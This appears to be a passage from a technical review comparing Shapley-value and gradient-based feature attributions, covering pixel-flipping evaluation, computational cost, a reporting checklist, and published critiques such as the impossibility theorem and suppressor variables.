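A method's ranking also depends on the kind of task. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) ranks 14 methods on tasks built from logical AND, OR and XOR. KernelSHAP's average rank varied from 3.94 on tasks that combined AND with OR to 10.25 on tasks that combined all three, and IG's varied from 2.44 to 7.13, so a result on one kind of interaction may not carry over to another.

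### Pixel-flipping is not a neutral referee

When two methods disagree, people often use pixel-flipping to decide which is better. This test replaces features with a reference value one at a time, from highest score to lowest, and records how quickly the output falls. A faster fall is taken as a sign of a better explanation. Insertion tests do the reverse, starting from an empty input and adding features.

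Every point on the pixel-flipping curve is the value of a coalition. Shapley values are averages of differences between such values, whereas gradients describe the effect of small changes, which the test never makes. Pixel-flipping is therefore closer to the Shapley value than to gradient-based scores. That doesn't guarantee that Shapley values will do better on the test, because the order that lowers the output fastest can differ from the order of average contributions.

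Take $f = 2x_1 + 3x_2x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$ with an all-zero baseline. The Shapley values are $(2, 1.5, 1.5)$ and gradient × input gives $(2,3,3)$. With ties broken in numerical order, the output falls from 5 as follows:

| Order of removal | After one | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value: 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient × input: 2, 3, 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Best possible: 2, 1, 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

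Gradient × input does better than the Shapley value if the test stops after one feature but worse if it stops after two, and neither gives the best order.

The result can also depend on the value that replaces a removed feature. Let $f = x_1 + x_2$ and $x = (5,2)$, and suppose the average input is $(4,0)$. Scores against an all-zero baseline are $(5,2)$, which ranks feature 1 first. Scores against the average input are $(1,2)$, which ranks feature 2 first. If the test replaces features with zeros, removing feature 1 first lowers the output from 7 to 2, while removing feature 2 first lowers it only to 5, so the zero-baseline scores do better. If the test uses average values, removing feature 1 first gives 6 and removing feature 2 first gives 5, so the average-baseline scores do better.

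The test uses only the order of the features, so it also can't detect scores that are all twice as large as they should be. And many of the altered inputs look nothing like the training data. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Hooker and colleagues showing that a fall in output may reflect the model's poor performance on such inputs, whether or not the explanation found the important features.

A comparison that tunes one method and leaves another at its default setting would tell us little, because settings affect the scores. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports gradient and LRP methods with settings chosen separately for pixel-flipping and for locating objects. Raising ε from 0.5 to 2 improved LRP-ε from 5.14 to 4.91 on one pixel-flipping score, where lower is better. The same change reduced one of its localisation scores, where higher is better, from 0.775 to 0.699.

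Different measures of faithfulness often rank methods differently. Fanale cites a 2022 benchmark by Gevaert and colleagues in which a group of methods including KernelSHAP did better on some measures and a gradient-based group did better on others. Whether a score can replace the Shapley value is a narrower question, and it is simpler to test this by measuring the score's distance from the Shapley value, without pixel-flipping.

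### Running time

The main reason to use a substitute is speed. In their 2021 review, Samek and colleagues measured about 204 explanations a second for LRP, 5.8 for IG and 2.4 for occlusion on VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. At those speeds, explaining 10,000 images takes 49 seconds with LRP, 29 minutes with IG and 69 minutes with occlusion. Current hardware is faster, but the ratios between the methods' speeds depend mainly on how many passes through the network each one needs.

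Shapley values can take much longer to compute than integrated gradients (IG). Suppose an image has 196 patches and one pass through the network takes a millisecond. Estimating the Shapley values from 400 permutations takes about 78,000 evaluations, or 78 seconds per image. If a gradient takes as long as three ordinary passes, IG with 50 steps takes about 0.15 seconds. For 10,000 images, the Shapley estimates would take about nine days and IG would take 25 minutes. Running the Shapley estimate on a sample of 300 images would take six and a half hours, which is often feasible.

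For large models, even sampling coalitions can take a lot of computation. Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, estimated Shapley values for six vision-language models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos. They treated each video frame and each word as a feature and used 5,000 coalitions per explanation. Their experiments covered 230 questions and took about 7,200 GPU hours, an average of 5.2 for each pair of model and question. That total includes further experiments, so a single explanation took less.

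Pollard and Wray chose 5,000 coalitions by comparing shorter runs with one of 10,000. They made the comparison on a single question with one of the older models, which saw 10 frames. Some of the other models saw up to 180 frames, and the error for those could be quite different. For a question with 180 frames and 39 words, computing the insertion and leave-one-out effects would take 440 evaluations, less than a tenth of the number Pollard and Wray used, so it would be a sensible first test before running the full computation.

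### Choosing a method and reporting the result

The table matches common situations to a reasonable first choice.

| Situation | First choice | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly linear logit | Gradient × input, or the midpoint gradient | Explain the logit, and confirm the match on a sample |
| Interactions between pairs only | Average of insertion and leave-one-out effects | The averages must sum to $v(N)$ |
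| Strong interactions, up to about 15 features | Exact enumeration | Multiply the cost by the number of background examples |
| Strong interactions, many features | Permutation sampling or KernelSHAP | Report standard errors; group features if necessary |
| Tree ensemble | TreeSHAP | Check which value function and output the software uses |
| Correlated features | Choose the value function first | Gradient scores can't generally replace conditional values |
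| Neural network, thousands of inputs | IG or expected gradients, with Shapley values on a sample | Use the same baselines for both |

Correlated features need the most care, because scores could pass every check against interventional Shapley values and still be useless for a question about conditional ones. If there are thousands of inputs to explain and IG fails the test, the analyst can use the sample to see which features or kinds of input cause the failure, and may be able to use Shapley values for those inputs alone.

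Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions. The right-hand column adapts it to a gradient-based score used in place of the Shapley value.

| Item | What to report | In this comparison |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Model, training and output | Logit or probability, and of which class |
| R2 | Features, grouping and display | Any summing over pixels or embedding entries, any use of absolute values |
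| R3 | Baseline or reference data | The baselines used for each method |
| R4 | Value function | Single-baseline, interventional or conditional |
| R5 | Path or sampling design | Number of IG steps and of permutations or coalitions |
| R6 | Axioms satisfied and not satisfied | Completeness, and how each method splits interactions |
| R7 | Approximation and randomness | Seeds, standard errors and agreement between two Shapley runs |
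| R8 | Sanity checks | Whether scores change after randomising the model's weights or the training labels |
| R9 | Faithfulness and stability | For pixel-flipping, the replacement value and how many features the test removes |
| R10 | Known failure modes | Correlated features, flat gradients, strong interactions |

The checklist doesn't cover how well a substitute agrees with the method it replaces. A report on a substitute should also give the number of inputs tested, how the analyst selected them, the three agreement measures and the worst case found. The worst case is needed because an average can hide a few inputs on which the methods give opposite explanations.

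Filling in every item doesn't make the answers correct. One of Sarpong and Commey's examples describes TreeSHAP on a boosted credit model with 1,000 reference records, and reports exact computation with no sampling error. That is true of the sum over coalitions, but a different set of 1,000 records would give somewhat different scores. The example also explains the probability of default, but boosted classifiers normally sum their trees' outputs in log-odds, and the exact algorithm applies on that scale. A reader can spot both problems only because the example states its reference data and its output.

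## What the scores do and do not show about a model

A gradient-based score can match the Shapley value exactly and still leave the user's question unanswered. Users often want to know which features could have changed the decision, what to change next, or which features matter in the world. Critics have shown that the scores can mislead on all three.

### An irrelevant feature can outscore a relevant one

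*Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2025) gives a regression tree with two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that are each 0 or 1. If $x_1 = 1$, the output is 1. If $x_1 = 0$, the output is −1/2 when $x_2 = 0$ and 3/2 when $x_2 = 1$. The input to explain is $(1,1)$.

They define relevance through abductive explanations. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. If those features keep their values, the output stays the same, or within a chosen tolerance, whatever values the other features take. Removing any feature from the set breaks this guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set. Here $x_1 = 1$ alone guarantees an output of 1 and $x_2 = 1$ alone does not, so feature 1 is relevant and feature 2 is irrelevant.

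Their value function is the average output over all inputs that agree with $x$ on the coalition, with every input equally likely. This makes the features independent, so the conditional and interventional value functions are the same.

| Coalition | Average output | Feature 1 adds | Feature 2 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| {1} | 1 | – | 0 |
| {2} | 5/4 | −1/4 | – |
| {1, 2} | 1 | – | – |

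Feature 1 scores 0 and feature 2 scores 1/4. Feature 1's scores of 1/2 against the baseline $(0,0)$ and −1/2 against $(0,1)$ cancel, and it scores 0 against the other two baselines because they already have $x_1 = 1$.

The problem can occur without averaging over baselines. Létoffé and colleagues also give a model that returns 1 if $x_1 = 1$ and $2x_2$ otherwise. With the single baseline $(0,0)$, the scores at $(1,1)$ are $(0,1)$.

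Some of the counterexamples look artificial because they treat class labels as numbers. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), an overview by the same three researchers, includes a classifier with the classes 0, 1, 4 and 7. The classifier's only relevant feature scores 0 and the two irrelevant ones score 0.083 and −0.5, but these scores would change if the classes were numbered differently.

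*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) answers this criticism. If the tree's outputs for $x_1 = 0$ are $1 - 6\alpha$ and $1 + 2\alpha$, the relevant feature scores 0 and the irrelevant one scores $\alpha$, which can be arbitrarily large. The paper also gives counterexamples among Boolean classifiers and smooth regression models. It is less clear how common such models are in practice, a question that *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) leaves to later research.

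The objection applies to integrated gradients too. Interpolating the tree linearly in each feature gives

$$f = -\tfrac12 + \tfrac32 x_1 + 2x_2 - 2x_1x_2.$$

This function is multilinear, so IG averaged over the same four baselines also gives $(0, 1/4)$. The gradient at $(1,1)$ is $(-1/2, 0)$, which is nonzero only for the relevant feature, but gradients don't identify relevant features in general. For the logical OR at $(1,1)$, either feature alone guarantees the output, so both are relevant, yet the gradient is zero for both.

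### Repairing the value function

In 2023, *Explainability is NOT a Game* called the whole concept of Shapley values for explainability fundamentally flawed. By 2025, Létoffé and colleagues attributed the problem only to the value function. Their main fix sets $v(S)$ to 1 if the coalition guarantees the prediction and to 0 otherwise. This changes the tree's scores to $(1,0)$. Létoffé and colleagues prove that, with this change, a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant.

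Unlike the usual scores, the repaired ones don't show how far a feature moved the output or in which direction, because they are never negative and always sum to 1. They are also harder to compute. For one restricted kind of logical circuit, computing them is NP-hard, while the usual scores take polynomial time. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which mainly concerns database queries, considers such scores viable candidates for fixing SHAP's theoretical drawbacks, but warns that counting abductive explanations is intractable for almost any interesting class of classifiers.

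A version that needs less computation runs the ordinary SHAP software on a function that returns 1 if the prediction is unchanged and 0 if it isn't. Létoffé and colleagues tried it on six decision trees with 112 possible inputs in total. Ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one on 43 of those inputs, and the modified version never did. These trees came from earlier counterexamples, so 43 in 112 does not estimate the usual failure rate. The modified version also has no guarantee, because the new function is itself a Boolean classifier. *The Explanation Game*, a later paper from 2025, separates the exact scores from the software's estimates and introduces a corrected tool, nuSHAP.

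The best defence of the standard score is that it reflects how learning a feature's value changes the expected output, rather than whether the feature is relevant at a particular input. Someone who learns only that $x_2 = 1$ should raise their estimate of the tree's output from 0.75 to 1.25, and feature 2's score reflects this. Feature 2 is also irrelevant only when $x_1 = 1$. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that a feature that never affects the output does get a score of zero under the interventional value function.

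Relevance can also change abruptly with the tolerance. Létoffé and colleagues set the tolerance for their tree at 0.5. The output at $(0,1)$ differs from 1 by exactly 0.5, so it counts as unchanged under their definition. Then $x_2 = 1$ also guarantees the prediction, and feature 2 is relevant after all. The example works with any smaller tolerance, including the exact equality that the 2026 overview requires.

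Despite the counterexamples, Shapley values still divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features. But a feature with a score of zero might have been able to change the prediction, and a feature with a larger score could not necessarily have changed it more easily.

### What the impossibility theorem proves

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study a task in which a user must choose between two hypotheses about how a model's output behaves as feature $j$ of a given input $x$ moves within a radius $\delta$ of its current value. For example, one hypothesis might be that the output rises and the other that it falls. The user sees the attribution at $x$ but not the model.

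The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. "Linear" here means that if a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and IG both qualify. There are two assumptions:

- The feature can take values on both sides of the interval, and the baseline distribution gives some weight to values outside it.
- The class of possible models is rich enough. It must include models that follow either hypothesis inside the interval and continue outside it as continuous functions made of two linear pieces. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models don't.

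Let specificity be the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, each in the worst case over the possible models. Then for any rule that uses only the attribution,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Ignoring the attribution and tossing a coin achieves equality, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

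For example, suppose two models each have one feature, with input $x = 1$ and baseline $b = 0$. Model A returns $x$. Model B rises in a straight line from 0 to 1.1 at $x = 0.9$, then falls with a slope of −1, so it also returns 1 at $x = 1$. Any complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both models, but raising the feature slightly increases A's output and decreases B's. The score depends on the model's output at the distant baseline, which can change without affecting the model's behaviour near $x$.

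By the same reasoning, a score near zero does not necessarily mean that a feature has no effect, because effects that cancel can also produce such a score. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an example of this common misreading, a clinical-trial study that interpreted Shapley values close to zero as meaning that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

Gradient × input is generally not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it. In the example, it correctly distinguishes the models, giving 1 for model A and −1 for model B. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient is always enough to determine whether a model is sensitive to sufficiently small changes. It can still fail for larger changes, because the slope may change within the interval.

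### How far the theorem reaches in practice

A worst-case result doesn't show that attributions are useless for typical models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also look at averages over models of the form $ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that the sign of a complete score disagrees with the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time if the average of $X^n$ over the baseline lies between 1/2 and 1. This holds if the baseline also has a mean of zero, but not under the stated condition alone. With $n = 2$ and a single baseline at 0.8, the signs disagree only about 2% of the time.

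They also trained networks on five tabular and three image data sets. One task was to decide whether to increase or decrease a feature, and another was to detect whether the model was sensitive to it. SHAP and IG performed about as well as guessing in almost all cases. Gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

Part of the poor result on the first task probably has a simpler cause, which is that the test takes a high score as a reason to increase the feature. In a linear model the score is $\beta_j(x_j - b_j)$, which has the same sign as $\beta_j$ only if the feature is above its baseline. With the mean as baseline, the test would therefore give the wrong direction about half the time, even for a linear model. Dividing the score by $x_j - b_j$ would always give the right one. A baseline of minimum values avoids this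 problem, and IG generally did better with that baseline.

Despite the theorem, one can still restrict the models, use gradients for very small changes, or run the model on changed inputs. To find out whether a higher income would help an applicant, one can raise the income and look at the output. Checking many features together takes more model evaluations. Bilodeau and colleagues consider ten features and a model whose output can't change faster than its input. They estimate that about 20,000 evaluations would detect over 90% of cases where a 5% change in the features can move the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms.

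SHAP and IG satisfy both of the theorem's requirements, and all complete methods agree perfectly on models A and B. These facts contradict Sarpong and Commey's description of the theorem as a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, so that methods must disagree. But the score the complete methods agree on for A and B doesn't show which way the output will move.

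### Features that only cancel noise

Suppose one microphone records a spoken answer, $z = 1$ for yes or $z = -1$ for no, plus background hum $\eta$, and a second microphone records only the hum. Then $x_1 = z + \eta$ and $x_2 = \eta$, so the model $x_1 - x_2$ recovers the answer perfectly. The second recording alone doesn't help predict the answer. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

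Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) analyse this kind of model in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. They call a feature important only if it is statistically associated with the target, so a suppressor should score zero. Suppose that the hum is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and that $z = 1$ and $\eta = 2$, so the input is $(3,2)$.

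| Method | Scores |
|---|---|
| Interventional Shapley value | (3, −2) |
| IG or gradient × input, baseline (0, 0) | (3, −2) |
| Conditional Shapley value | (0.82, 0.18) |
| Shapley value, IG or gradient × input, baseline (2, 2) | (1, 0) |

The objection therefore applies to both families. Even conditional values, which take the correlation into account, give the suppressor some credit, because knowing the hum improves the prediction once the first recording is known. Pixel-flipping doesn't reveal the problem either, since removing the suppressor makes the predictions worse.

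The suppressor scores zero in the last row of the table because the baseline contains the same hum as the input. Wilming and colleagues describe a version of deep Taylor decomposition that similarly uses an estimate of the noise as its root point. The baseline $(2,2)$ is a counterexample to their claim that IG gives the suppressor a non-zero score for every baseline that differs from the input.

The usual reply is that an attribution describes the model, not the data. This model uses the second microphone. If that microphone fails and reads 0, the output jumps from 1 to 3, and an engineer can see this effect in the score of −2. A method that gave the suppressor a score of zero would hide the dependence.

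This defends the score, but not every conclusion people draw from it. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that changing a suppressor may have no effect on the target in the real world. For example, turning down the hum doesn't change the speaker's answer. The paper also notes that a model may use an attribute only to remove related variation from other features. A large score for age is therefore not enough for an auditor to conclude that the model favours one age group.

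The proposed definition of importance is too narrow to replace the usual scores. Suppose the target is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins shows heads. Each coin is statistically independent of the target, so neither counts as important, even though the two coins together determine it. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that their definition considers one feature at a time and that future work needs to cover interactions.

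It is also unclear how much suppressors matter in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found in simulations that SHAP, LRP and several other methods failed to reject them. The paper says their effect on real explanations is hard to estimate and may differ between fields, and it recommends simulations with realistic data from each field.

### Do the axioms describe a good explanation?

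Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, question whether the Shapley axioms have much to do with explanation. They mainly criticize additivity, which is required to prove that the Shapley value is unique. They find little meaning in the sum of two games and quote a game theory textbook that calls the axiom "mathematically convenient". Without additivity, other rules become possible, such as dividing the total equally among all features that aren't dummies.

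Additivity has a concrete meaning for ensembles, where it lets TreeSHAP score each tree separately and add up the results. Young showed in 1985 that the Shapley value can also be derived without additivity, by requiring consistency instead. IG and gradient × input are linear in the model too, so rejecting additivity would also count against them.

Another complaint is that when a model multiplies $n$ independent features that each have a mean of zero, each feature's Shapley value is $f(x)/n$, however large or small the feature's own value is. With two features at $(10, 0.1)$, both score 1/2. Expected gradients gives the same result, and gradient × input with the mean as baseline gives both features 1. One can reply that the output is zero on average unless both values are known, and that 10 is larger than 0.1 only in particular units. Still, these scores do not show which value was unusual.

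Kumar and colleagues also draw on research into how people explain things to one another. People usually ask why one outcome happened rather than another. SHAP compares the prediction with an average, which may not be the model's output for any possible input. Users can solve this by choosing a real case as a single baseline.

People are also selective about which causes they cite. In one of the paper's examples, a beetle grows long wings if the temperature is right and the beetle has at least one of two mutations. If it has both, neither mutation is necessary, and people prefer to cite the temperature. Kumar and colleagues think this preference fundamentally conflicts with dividing the outcome among all three causes. With a baseline of zero for each cause, the Shapley values and IG scores are 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation, so the preferred cause still gets the highest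 score. Gradient × input gives $(1,0,0)$, which matches the preference even better.

The scores are less helpful for deciding what to do next. Kumar and colleagues use the model $f = 2 - (x-1)^2$ with a standard normal feature. At $x = 1$ the output is 2 and the average output is 0, so the feature scores 2. A person might respond by raising $x$ further, but the output is already at its maximum. The gradient there is zero, which correctly indicates that a small change won't help. The score only accounts for the output's difference from the average, so finding out how to change the output requires a separate search.

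Studies also suggest that people misunderstand the scores. Kumar and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and others in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP plots represent, yet used them to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. In another study, managers judged a model useful because its most important features matched their intuitions. An experiment by Weerts and others found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct. Gradient-based scores could just as easily have these problems, since users see a similar list or chart.

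According to Herren and Hahn, Chen and colleagues replied in 2020 that users must work out which version of the Shapley value suits their problem, but that the general approach is sound. This is a reasonable answer to the mathematical objections, many of which depend on the value function or the baseline, but a weaker one to the evidence about users, because someone who misreads the chart is unlikely to choose the right version.
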